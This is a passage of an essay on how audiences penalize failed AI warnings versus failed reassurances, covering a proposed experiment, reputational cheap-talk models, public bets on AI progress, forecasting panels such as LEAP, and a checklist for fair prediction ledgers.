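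The visibility of a missed date probably best explains what happened to *AI 2027*. Its title gave journalists a deadline, and its authors kept publishing new medians that anyone could compare with that deadline. A skeptic who says AI will never understand anything has no date to postpone. Visibility also explains why Hubinger may escape a penalty. As Mueller remarks, few people will notice if we are still here in a decade, because an uneventful year isn't news. But a dated reassurance should be as exposed as a dated alarm, so the penalty is more for giving dates than for warning.

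### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment or survey appears to have compared the penalties for failed warnings and failed reassurances about AI. A fairly cheap online study could compare them. Participants would read about an invented expert who forecast whether AI agents would shut down a hospital network by a certain date. Half would read that the expert predicted the attack, but it didn't happen. The rest would read that the expert predicted no attack, but one happened.

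The study would also vary how sure the expert was (60% or 90%) and who employed them (an AI company or a university), giving eight versions. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a failed forecast is 0.92 at 60% confidence and 2.30 at 90%. It is the same for false alarms and false reassurance, so the two errors are matched exactly on confidence.

To measure credibility, researchers should ask participants how likely some new danger is, show them the same expert's opinion of it, and ask again. Half of those opinions should be warnings and half reassurances. Participants should also rate the expert before they learn the outcome, because they may already think an expert who warns is more competent than one who reassures.

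The number of participants in each version depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size) and the usual 5% significance threshold:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2, which most researchers would call small, requires about 390 people per version, or about 3,120 for all eight. The main comparison would then have 1,560 people on each side and could detect a difference of about 0.1. The study could also detect a 0.2 change in the gap between the penalties for the two errors when the expert's employer changes.

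The main complication is that the false reassurance ends with a hospital under attack and the false alarm doesn't, so participants might punish the harm rather than the misjudgment, as they may have done in the nuclear plant study. Half of each group should read about a test on a dummy network, where nobody could get hurt. If the gap between the two penalties appears only in the hospital story, it comes from the harm.

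With a few extra questions, the same study could test all four explanations.

| Explanation | What to measure or vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | How likely participants thought AI disasters were beforehand | False alarms cost more among people who doubted the danger, and less among those who expected it |
| Motive | The expert's employer, and what participants think it gains | The gap changes with the employer |
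| Group loyalty | Whether participants think the expert is on their side | People forgive either error by their own side |
| Visibility | A separate group sees the forecasts in a news feed, with or without a year in the headline | The gap appears in the feed but not when everyone learns the outcome |

An invented expert has no followers, so the study would probably overstate how much a loyal audience punishes either error. Two real forecasts could help correct for that. One is *AI 2027*, whose title year ends on December 31, 2027. The other is Marcus's flat statement that AGI won't arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Researchers could survey each forecast's followers now and survey the same people again after each date.

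## What unequal penalties lead each camp to say

People who speak only to protect their reputations will keep quiet about unlikely dangers, however terrible, unless audiences penalize false reassurance far more heavily than false alarms. Without that difference, warners have a reason to be vague and skeptics have a reason to deny almost everything. But attention probably influences what both camps say about AI more than penalties do, because a striking claim gets attention at once, while a penalty comes late or never.

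### The speaker's threshold

Suppose a speaker loses F in reputation for a false alarm and M for a false reassurance. By the same arithmetic as for the harms of the two errors, warning of a danger with probability p is better for the speaker's reputation only if

p > F / (F + M)

This threshold matches the socially best one only if the speaker's penalties happen to be in the same proportion as the harms.

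The table applies the formula to a danger that is present in one case in 100 and for which the best threshold for society is 1%. The speaker is as skilled as the cautious and reluctant sources described earlier.

| Penalties | Speaker warns above | Share of real dangers that get a warning |
|---|---|---|
| F is four times M | 80% | 1% |
| F and M are equal | 50% | 7% |
| M is nine times F | 10% | 38% |
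| M is 99 times F | 1% | 83% |

With equal penalties, the speaker says nothing about 93% of real dangers, because the evidence is rarely strong enough to raise the probability of danger from 1% to 50%. Students in the salting experiment seemed to penalize a miss about twice as heavily as a false alarm. At that ratio, the speaker would warn once the probability reached 33%, but would still warn about only 13% of real dangers.

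A fair audience wouldn't solve this. Suppose listeners know that a good source would be cautious, and they update their trust by Bayes' rule. Starting from 0.5, trust goes to 0.66 after a hit, 0.55 after an all-clear, 0.44 after a false alarm and 0.09 after a miss. A speaker who wants the highest average trust should then warn only when the chance of harm is above about 15%. The penalty for a miss is seven times the penalty for a false alarm, but a miss is so unlikely that staying quiet is usually still the better choice for the speaker.

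### When nobody is left to object

The reputational penalty for a false reassurance about extinction, M, is close to zero because nobody would survive to withdraw their trust. The threshold for warning therefore rises to nearly 100%. A correct warning brings no credit either, so concern for reputation alone would not lead anyone to warn of extinction unless they were practically certain of it.

In practice, M might be slightly above zero, because a disaster could unfold slowly enough for people to penalize those who had reassured them, or smaller accidents could discredit the reassurance first. But even if M were 1% of F, the threshold would be 99%.

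The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, tells a story about this in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. A queen rules an island whose volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her experts study the lava honestly and occasionally tell her it looks odd. Others belong to a cult that secretly consults a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The queen punishes the honest experts for their false alarms and promotes the cultists, who are right every year. After 500 years only cultists are left, the volcano erupts, and everyone dies.

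The queen can hardly tell the two groups apart by their results. A cultist has a 97% chance of a 30-year career without an eruption. An honest expert who raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet years has a 45% chance of raising at least one in that time.

M can also be small when there are survivors. Another of Alexander's characters, a weatherman in a port town, never predicts hurricanes. When one sinks the ships, the businessmen, journalists and politicians who had liked his forecasts take his side, and he keeps his job. Real audiences are sometimes harsher, as they were with the official who calmed people in L'Aquila.

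*Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, by Camara and Dupuis, describes another way to escape a penalty. In their model, the more an expert's prediction makes people believe that something will happen, the more they later learn about whether it did. An expert who plays down a danger therefore makes it less likely that anyone will check. For example, if a consultant persuades an AI company that a model isn't worth testing for a dangerous ability, no test will contradict the consultant, whereas a warning would have led to a test that might refute it.

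### Saying what people already expect

Economists study this kind of incentive as "reputational cheap talk", where "cheap" means that sending a false message carries no direct penalty. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who sees private evidence, makes a prediction and wants to seem well informed. An evaluator later compares the prediction with the outcome and updates the expert's reputation by Bayes' rule. Although the expert has no stake in the outcome and the evaluator makes no mistakes, the expert's reports are less than fully honest in almost every version of the model. In the main examples, experts shift their predictions toward what people already expected, because a surprising prediction is likely to look like it came from bad evidence.

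The simplest version has two outcomes and equal penalties for both errors. Suppose experts' evidence points the right way 75% of the time. Experts then report it honestly only if the probability of danger was between 25% and 75% before they saw the evidence. If it was 1%, evidence of danger should raise an expert's estimate to about 3%. Danger is still very unlikely, so the expert looks best by saying everything is fine. At 1%, experts would report honestly only if their evidence was right at least 99% of the time.

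Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory with 94 people in a laboratory. Each ball in the game had a shell and a hidden core, either of which could be blue or orange, and came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, the shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, the shell's color was unrelated to the core's. A reporter saw the shell and told an evaluator its color. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

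Blue cores made up 60% of the balls in some rounds and 80% in others. Before seeing the shell, reporters had to choose between a plan to tell the truth and a plan to say "blue" every time. They chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% of the time in the 80% rounds, so they were less honest when the outcome was more predictable, as the theory implies. But they also chose to always say "blue" about half the time in the 60% rounds, where honesty paid slightly better.

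If we treat orange, the less likely color, as the danger, the experiment also gives values for F and M. In the 80% rounds, evaluators should have started from a 50% chance that the urn was informative. On average, they lowered this to 17% after a mistaken report of orange and to 30% after a mistaken report of blue, so the penalty was 33 points for a false alarm and 20 for a miss. Once we include the small rewards for being right, a reporter should have said "orange" only if the chance of an orange core was above 58%. That chance was only 43% when the shell was orange, so a reporter who saw an orange shell did better to lie and say "blue".

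Evaluators were harsher on the misses than they should have been. Because so many reporters said "blue" regardless of what they saw, a mistaken "blue" was weak evidence about the urn and should have lowered the estimate only to 44%. This harshness made lying less profitable, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

The experiment probably exaggerates the fair penalty for a false alarm about AI. Its rules didn't let reporters say "orange" after seeing a blue shell, so a mistaken report of orange proved that the urn was uninformative. In public debate, people can raise alarms they don't believe, so a false alarm is a weaker indication of how good their evidence was.

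### How warners protect themselves

The easiest way for a warner to reduce F is to leave out the date. If a warning can never be proved wrong, F and the threshold are both about zero, so the warner can safely warn about anything. But listeners learn much less from a warning without a date. Critics mocked *AI 2027* when its authors revised their forecasts, well before 2027 had arrived, and other warners could reasonably decide not to give years.

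People who give warnings can also tone them down. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists have done this. In 2001 the United Nations' climate panel projected that seas would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but they rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's projections also left out greenhouse gases from melting permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues mainly blame scientific norms of restraint, which lead researchers to demand stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions. In a passage that Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* quotes, they also suggest that scientists may fear looking like "alarmist fear-mongers".

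This is decent evidence that scientists underestimated some changes but weak evidence about why. Ice sheets are hard to model, and the panel's first report predicted more warming than occurred. RealClimate (2019), a climate science blog, questions whether scientists hold back dire conclusions and points out that the papers making this argument contain the same caveats they criticize.

A third option is to find an audience that likes alarm. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. A year later, he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Both predictions were badly wrong, but he went on warning about overpopulation for about 50 years, and in 2015 he said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". For someone like Ehrlich, F may be near zero with the listeners who matter most.

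### Why broad denials work

Skeptics can protect themselves by denying everything. Alexander imagines a futurist who dismisses every grand claim from a technology company, and who could be replaced by a rock carved with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING". The message would nearly always be right, but it would be wrong in the rare case that people consult futurists about.

Alexander also worries that people who secretly follow the rock create false confidence. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that a new disease won't become a pandemic. They consult several experts, who all agree and cite sophisticated reasons, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were secretly using the same rule of thumb, the person has cut their estimate of the danger from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 without learning anything.

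In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the futurist would do badly once somebody kept score, because his Brier score would "explode" as soon as one improbable thing happened. That would happen with a logarithmic score, but not with a Brier score. If the futurist gives 0% to 1,000 events and one of them happens, his total Brier penalty is 1.000. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 0.1% chance would receive 0.999. So a forecaster who rules everything out can look almost as good as a well-calibrated one under a mild scoring rule.

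Mowshowitz objects more convincingly that "nothing ever changes" is right far less than 99.9% of the time. Countries do collapse into dictatorship, and cryptocurrency did become a big business. The record on AI capabilities supports him, since the best-known flat denials have proved wrong. But anyone who has said each year that AI wouldn't kill a million people in the next 12 months has been right every time. So a skeptic who wants to protect their reputation would do better to deny AI's dangers than its abilities.

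Broad reassurance can also be good for the people who hear it. Alexander's essay includes a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in her career and miss three fatal cancers, two of which treatment could have stopped, or one preventable death per 80,000 patients. At $100 per test, testing everyone would cost $8 million per life saved, before counting the harm from unnecessary treatment. Whether the doctor is negligent depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with unnecessary tests and treatment, and that comparison is very different for extinction.

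Another reason M may be low for skeptics is that, in Mowshowitz's view, people conveniently forget the errors of those who defend the accepted view, because the opposing claim sounded ridiculous at the time. He also says a professional debunker's real job is to get clicks.

Sounding certain gets attention for people who warn about AI as well as for skeptics. Luu quotes Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt". In his view, someone who sees both merit and hype in AI gets either no reaction or "scorn from both sides". He also thinks the attention reinforces itself, so that a provocative opinion gradually becomes a personal brand that its owner can't drop.

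Favoring bold speakers can be reasonable, though. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents a model in which a judge must choose between an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. If the judge favored plausible, moderate messages, the quack could supply them, and the expert would be tempted to do the same. In the best equilibrium, the judge leans toward the more extreme message, which removes that temptation and lets the expert tell the truth. But the quack copies the expert's mix of messages so well that the judge still can't tell them apart. An audience that rewarded extreme claims about AI could therefore encourage some honest warnings, but it would also hear confident, unfounded claims.

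### Forecasters who warn too much

If audiences penalize false reassurance more heavily than false alarms, speakers would be expected to warn too readily. Rain forecasts are the usual example. *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy* (Cook, 2012) explains that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but hardly notice when predicted rain fails to arrive. Commercial forecasters therefore say 20% when they think the chance is 5%. *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (Olson, 2014) reports that local television forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain most.

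Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The cause of this bias is less certain, but Bickel and Kim suspect the software. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentage to fit. The program seems to have treated all chances below 30% as more or less the same.

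Cook also says forecasters avoid 50% because it sounds indecisive. But Bickel and Kim found the same gap at 50% in forecasts eight and nine days ahead, which computers produced with almost no human editing. The upward bias for same-day forecasts was about three times as large from April to September as in the colder months. That fits the picnic theory, although it could also mean the software handled summer storms badly. So the rain forecasts are consistent with the formula but don't confirm it.

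Audiences can also switch which error they punish. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes US intelligence agencies as caught in "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted the agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for wrongly reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. An agency that has just missed a threat lowers its threshold for warning, gets a reputation for false alarms, and raises the threshold again until the next miss.

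None of this makes the agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers think it may make the agency worse at this, because analysts put their effort into defending old judgments and giving policymakers the answers they want. Agencies also have a reason to obscure their records so that critics have less to attack. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that their diagrams showing how much accuracy is lost are speculative.

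Accountability for results can still help if people know the standard in advance. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament and found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits.

Opinion about AI may be swinging in a similar way. GPT-5's disappointing launch led officials and bloggers to declare that people warning about AI had been wrong, and a year later warnings of extinction were on CNN and Fox. A commentator who became calmer after the launch and more worried after the broadcasts may have been following the audience rather than the evidence. But AI improved a lot in between, so becoming more worried wasn't necessarily pandering.

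### What else speakers want

A model in which speakers care only about later penalties can't explain why some people warn of extinction. They can't expect credit if they are right, so under this model they would keep quiet unless they were practically certain. But Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction at just over 10%.

Attention is one likely reason. If a warning brings an immediate gain of G, whether or not it comes true, the threshold becomes (F − G) / (F + M). Suppose F and M are both 10. The threshold is 50% with no gain from attention and 5% with a gain of 9. With a gain of 10, the speaker should warn about everything. For extinction, where M is zero, a gain of 9 lowers the threshold from 100% to 10%. If skeptics instead gain 10 from denial, with F and M both 10, they should never warn.

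The best-known warners and skeptics have mostly kept their platforms after failed forecasts, so F and M may both be small compared with G. That would explain why Ed Zitron gave a deadline for the AI bubble to pop, even though he should have avoided one under the formula for guarding a reputation. If so, making the two penalties equal wouldn't change much unless audiences also increased both.

Many speakers also want to tell the truth. In the experiment with the balls, about 30% of reporters were mostly honest even in the rounds where honesty cost them money. Whether this is enough to make them warn people depends on the penalties. If both penalties are 10, a speaker who sees a 10% chance of danger expects to lose 9 by warning people and 1 by reassuring them, so they will warn only if being honest is worth more than 8 to them. Hubinger and Jacob Coxon may care that much about honesty, and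 even one of their critics accepted that they were sincere.

Money and allies can also outweigh reputation. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, which gives him a reason to be reassuring regardless of the penalties. A commentator whose friends and paying readers all belong to one camp probably loses more by agreeing with the other side than by making a bad forecast.

Audiences can try to correct for this. Anyone who had read Bickel and Kim could have treated The Weather Channel's 20% as about 5%, while accepting its same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% as stated. But that correction relied on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes.

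Discounting reports for expected bias can also encourage that bias. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a computer programmed to treat every report as honest, honesty in the 60% rounds rose from 49% to about 66%. Honesty did not improve with a computer that started with an uncertain estimate and updated it based on reporters' behavior. An evaluator who assumes that everyone says "blue" regardless should learn nothing from the report, and so should not penalize the reporter when the core is orange. Likewise, if people expect even well-informed AI executives to say that their products are safe, an executive who says so and turns out to be wrong will lose little credibility.

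## Bets, scored forecasts and public ledgers

Audiences can penalize false alarms and false reassurances fairly only if someone keeps a record of who said what and how sure they were. Bets, forecasting panels and public ledgers are attempts to keep such a record for AI. The panels come closest because they ask people who disagree the same questions and can score all the answers by one rule. Bets cover only people willing to bet, and two ledgers that opened in 2026 list almost no denials.

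### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Others require expert skill, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

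The loser of the bet gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

Marcus needs AI to fail at only three tasks, so he would win even if it could do everything on the list except write great books, write great screenplays and make great discoveries. A win for him therefore wouldn't mean that AI had stalled, but a loss would be serious because both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI. They are mainly staking their reputations, and the money matters less than the odds suggest. Both promised to donate the same amounts whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

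On September 2, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of the bet's tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. The major mathematical proofs of that autumn came after Marcus wrote this. The judges might count the Riemann proof as a "paradigm-shifting" discovery, but the task allows little or no human involvement, and Levent Alpöge had guided Claude for months.

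### Offers that Musk ignored

Marcus has also tried several times to bet with Elon Musk. Marcus (2022) described a $100,000 offer, which grew to $500,000. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered him $1 million. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus offered another $1 million. Musk didn't respond to either million-dollar offer.

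A bet can penalize an overclaim only if the person who made the claim accepts the bet. Musk lost nothing by ignoring Marcus's offers, even though the 2024 forecast failed. Marcus probably lost little by making them. He wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that 93% of participants in a prediction market, including him, expected Musk to decline the 2024 bet, and that he would decline too in Musk's place. Because Marcus expected a refusal, his offer is weak evidence of confidence. Silence from a billionaire like Musk is also weak evidence of doubt.

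### Skeptics who lost, or expect to

Daniel Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu is the clearest case of a skeptic losing a bet about AI. In March 2025 Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, staked $750 against $250 from Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to work on its own and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge the result.

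By February 2026 Litt expected to lose his bet. He conceded in August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems, although no AI paper had yet met the bet's terms. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that he had expected a model that could write one *Annals* paper to be able to write any of them. Instead, models became superhuman at some parts of mathematics, and those strengths made up for skills they lacked.

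Losing doesn't seem to have hurt Litt's standing. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) called the February statement "very interesting", and in April Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted him on how AI was changing the field. Litt had stated limited confidence, explained his error and conceded years before he had to. But his authority comes mostly from his mathematics, so a similar loss might do more harm to a commentator known only for forecasts.

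Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, has nearly lost a similar bet. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on five out of six exams by January 30, 2029. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A that would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

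Caplan got publicity rather than disgrace. The next month, The Guardian ran the headline *This economist won every bet he made on the future. Then he tested ChatGPT* (2023). In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan later admitted that Barnett "seems likely to beat me" and was ready to bet against him again. Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to make the world "extremely crazy", also bet against Caplan, staking $1,000 against $5,000 on whether the world economy will quadruple or halve by the end of 2044.

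A commenter on Econlib complained in 2016 that Caplan couldn't lose, because he would look like a genius if he won and get credit for his courage in betting if he didn't. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath" encourages this, since he promises never to shame an opponent who loses. There's a good case for the oath, because few people would bet if losing ruined them. But it means bets are better at recording errors than at penalizing them.

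Losing a bet can also improve someone's later forecasts. Barnett and Besiroglu had once bet that AI would progress slowly, on terms listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. They paid up early, and each then bet on faster progress.

### What the odds leave out

A bet reveals less about confidence than a stated probability does, because it shows only whether each side thinks an event is more or less likely than the odds imply. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), for example, sets out a wager on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side should think the chance is above 20%, but their estimate could be 21% or 90%.

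Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) made a similar bet about an alarm, described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The table gives each bet's break-even probability, at which neither side expects to gain.

| Event | Staked on it happening | Staked against | Break-even chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 (Brundage) | $2,000 (Marcus) | 91% | Open |
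| AI writes *Annals*-level papers by 2030 | $250 (Besiroglu) | $750 (Litt) | 25% | Litt conceded |
| AI gets five A's in six exams by January 2029 | $500 (Barnett) | $500 (Caplan) | 50% | Open; Caplan expects to lose |
| 15% growth in one year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 (MacAskill and others) | $240,000 (Moll and Ho) | 20% | Open |
| The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | $5,000 (Remmelt) | $25,000 (Abramovitch) | 17% | Abramovitch has asked for payment |

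The bet defined a crash as at least two of three events, including OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion and Anthropic's falling below $400 million. By early 2026 both companies were so far above those levels that Abramovitch considered the bet won.

The exact terms of a bet can also affect who wins more than the underlying disagreement does. In 2008 Caplan bet that no major country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't formally leave until the end of January 2020, so he won by about a month. Readers of his blog still argue over whether one country's exit was a sensible test of whether the EU was collapsing.

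An independent judge helps when a bet's terms are unclear. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that AI would master complicated image prompts within three years. He claimed victory that September, but an independent evaluation rejected the claim. Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he eventually won with images from ChatGPT.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they're right, so Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, pays first. He gave Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the same terms in 2017.

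That is a good deal for the warner only if the chance of extinction is above 50%, ignoring the benefit of having the money early. Someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance at just over 10% within ten years, shouldn't take the bet. At exactly 10%, the fair repayment on $250 would be about $278, and an extra $28 over several years is hardly more than ordinary interest. So these bets mostly attract extreme pessimists. Colbourn thinks doom is about 90% likely if AGI arrives, according to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which describes a second bet with him that ends in 2027.

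### Panels that ask everyone

Forecasting panels avoid several of these problems by asking people for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought superforecasters together with subject experts. Participants gave probabilities, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their numbers. Someone who gave a danger a 1% chance therefore left as clear a record as someone who gave it 20%. But the long-range questions, including those about extinction, can't be scored for decades.

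The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts every month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI has moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this could be real learning or a habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Because LEAP returns to the same people, it can show which of them changed their minds and whether they were right to do so.

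The choice of deadlines affects the scores a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Since this happened in 2026, that forecast receives a logarithmic penalty of only 0.51, even though it may have hidden a belief that progress would be slow. Todd's 7% for December 2027 receives a penalty five times as large. A panel should therefore ask about near dates as well as distant ones.

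LEAP has made at least one serious mistake in presenting a survey question, which asked panelists to predict what other people would later judge, not how likely the event was. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised both its report and the announcement after readers objected. The panel also has a funder with a view of its own. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a $1,071,000 grant from its program on the risks of advanced AI. The funding doesn't seem to have pushed the answers toward alarm, since Murphy and colleagues found that most forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

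There is little sign that panel scores have changed anyone's influence. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), The Economist covered LEAP as a check on grand claims about AI, but the coverage drew attention to the project rather than to its most accurate members. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than the experts did, yet they are still the panel's standard comparison group. Dropping them would be an overreaction, since they matched the experts on the 2022 questions overall. The best example of accuracy bringing influence is probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who built his reputation outside any panel.

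### Ledgers of failed predictions

Public ledgers can cover predictions by people who would never join a panel or accept a bet, but whoever runs the ledger chooses which claims to include. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has a web address that alludes to the boy who cried wolf. It sorts entries under AGI, superintelligence, the singularity (runaway technological change), and jobs and society. Entries can be marked "falsified" or "open", with no category for predictions that came true.

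The archive's 18 oldest entries, from 1958 to 2017, all predict that AI will gain some ability or have some large effect, and the archive marks 17 of them false. Some of the grading is doubtful. Mark Zuckerberg's entry describes a company goal, not a forecast. Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate one-second mental tasks "either now or in the near future", but the archive gave him a deadline of 2021.

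AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is more careful. It can record hits, links to evidence, and publishes a history of each grade. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts, all of them predictions of progress. The only hit was the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and two by AI executives about 2025. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so the observed rate of one in five is only weak evidence against people who predict progress.

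The AI Forecast Ledger doesn't list any skeptical forecasts that proved wrong either. It records Yudkowsky's correct forecast about the Olympiad, on which he had a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but it doesn't record a miss for Christiano. The one clearly skeptical entry, Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is a decade away, is still pending. An entry about AI agents earning revenue was listed in the August 15 issue but was gone from the front page by September 4.

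Both sites also grade Hinton on the number of radiologists, but in the words they quote, he also claimed that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. That is a claim about capability and needs a separate grade.

Selection can distort a count even if every grade is right. Suppose a share f of all predictions fail, and a ledger is w times as likely to list a failure as a success. Then:

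share of entries that are failures = wf / (wf + 1 − f)

If 30% of predictions fail and an archive is four times as likely to include a failure as a success, 63% of its entries will be failures. If the archive excludes successes, all of its settled entries will be failures.

Adding the opposite of each listed forecast wouldn't fix this. Skeptics who had denied the AI Forecast Ledger's five settled predictions would have been right four times, because the ledger collects the "loudest" claims, and executives' loud promises tend to be premature. The ledger misses progress that nobody loudly promised. For example, most LEAP panelists underestimated AI's scores on hard mathematics, and a list of bold promises wouldn't record that error.

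Timing creates a less obvious bias. A forecast about whether AI will do something by 2030 can be settled before then only if AI does it. Litt could lose his bet after 17 months, but he would have had to wait about five years to win it. A ledger that counts claims as soon as they are settled will therefore make capability skeptics look worse than they are, at least at first.

Some ledgers and forecasters do better. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk alongside Marcus, who had predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus also grades himself and counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Self-grading can be useful, but the forecaster picks both the claims and the grades. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top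 mathematics journal that year. She first thought it had clearly failed, but when she checked, the case was more ambiguous, and she published both the error and her doubt about it.

### A checklist for a fair ledger

1. Sample claims before knowing the outcomes. A ledger could pick 40 commentators from all camps, draw five forecasts at random from what each published in a given month, and then close the list.
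2. Include denials, and enter both sides of every bet. Keep claims about what AI can do apart from claims about how dangerous it is.
3. Record the exact words, the deadline and the speaker's confidence. If the speaker won't give a probability, several readers should estimate one independently, and the ledger should publish the range.
4. Score every claim by one rule, and wait for the deadline before including it in anyone's average, even if the outcome is clear sooner. Count a forecast that someone repeats every year as one forecast.
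5. Have judges grade the outcome without knowing who made the claim. They should have no stake in the result.
6. Publish corrections. Entries that the ledger regrades or removes should stay visible, with the date and the reason for the change.
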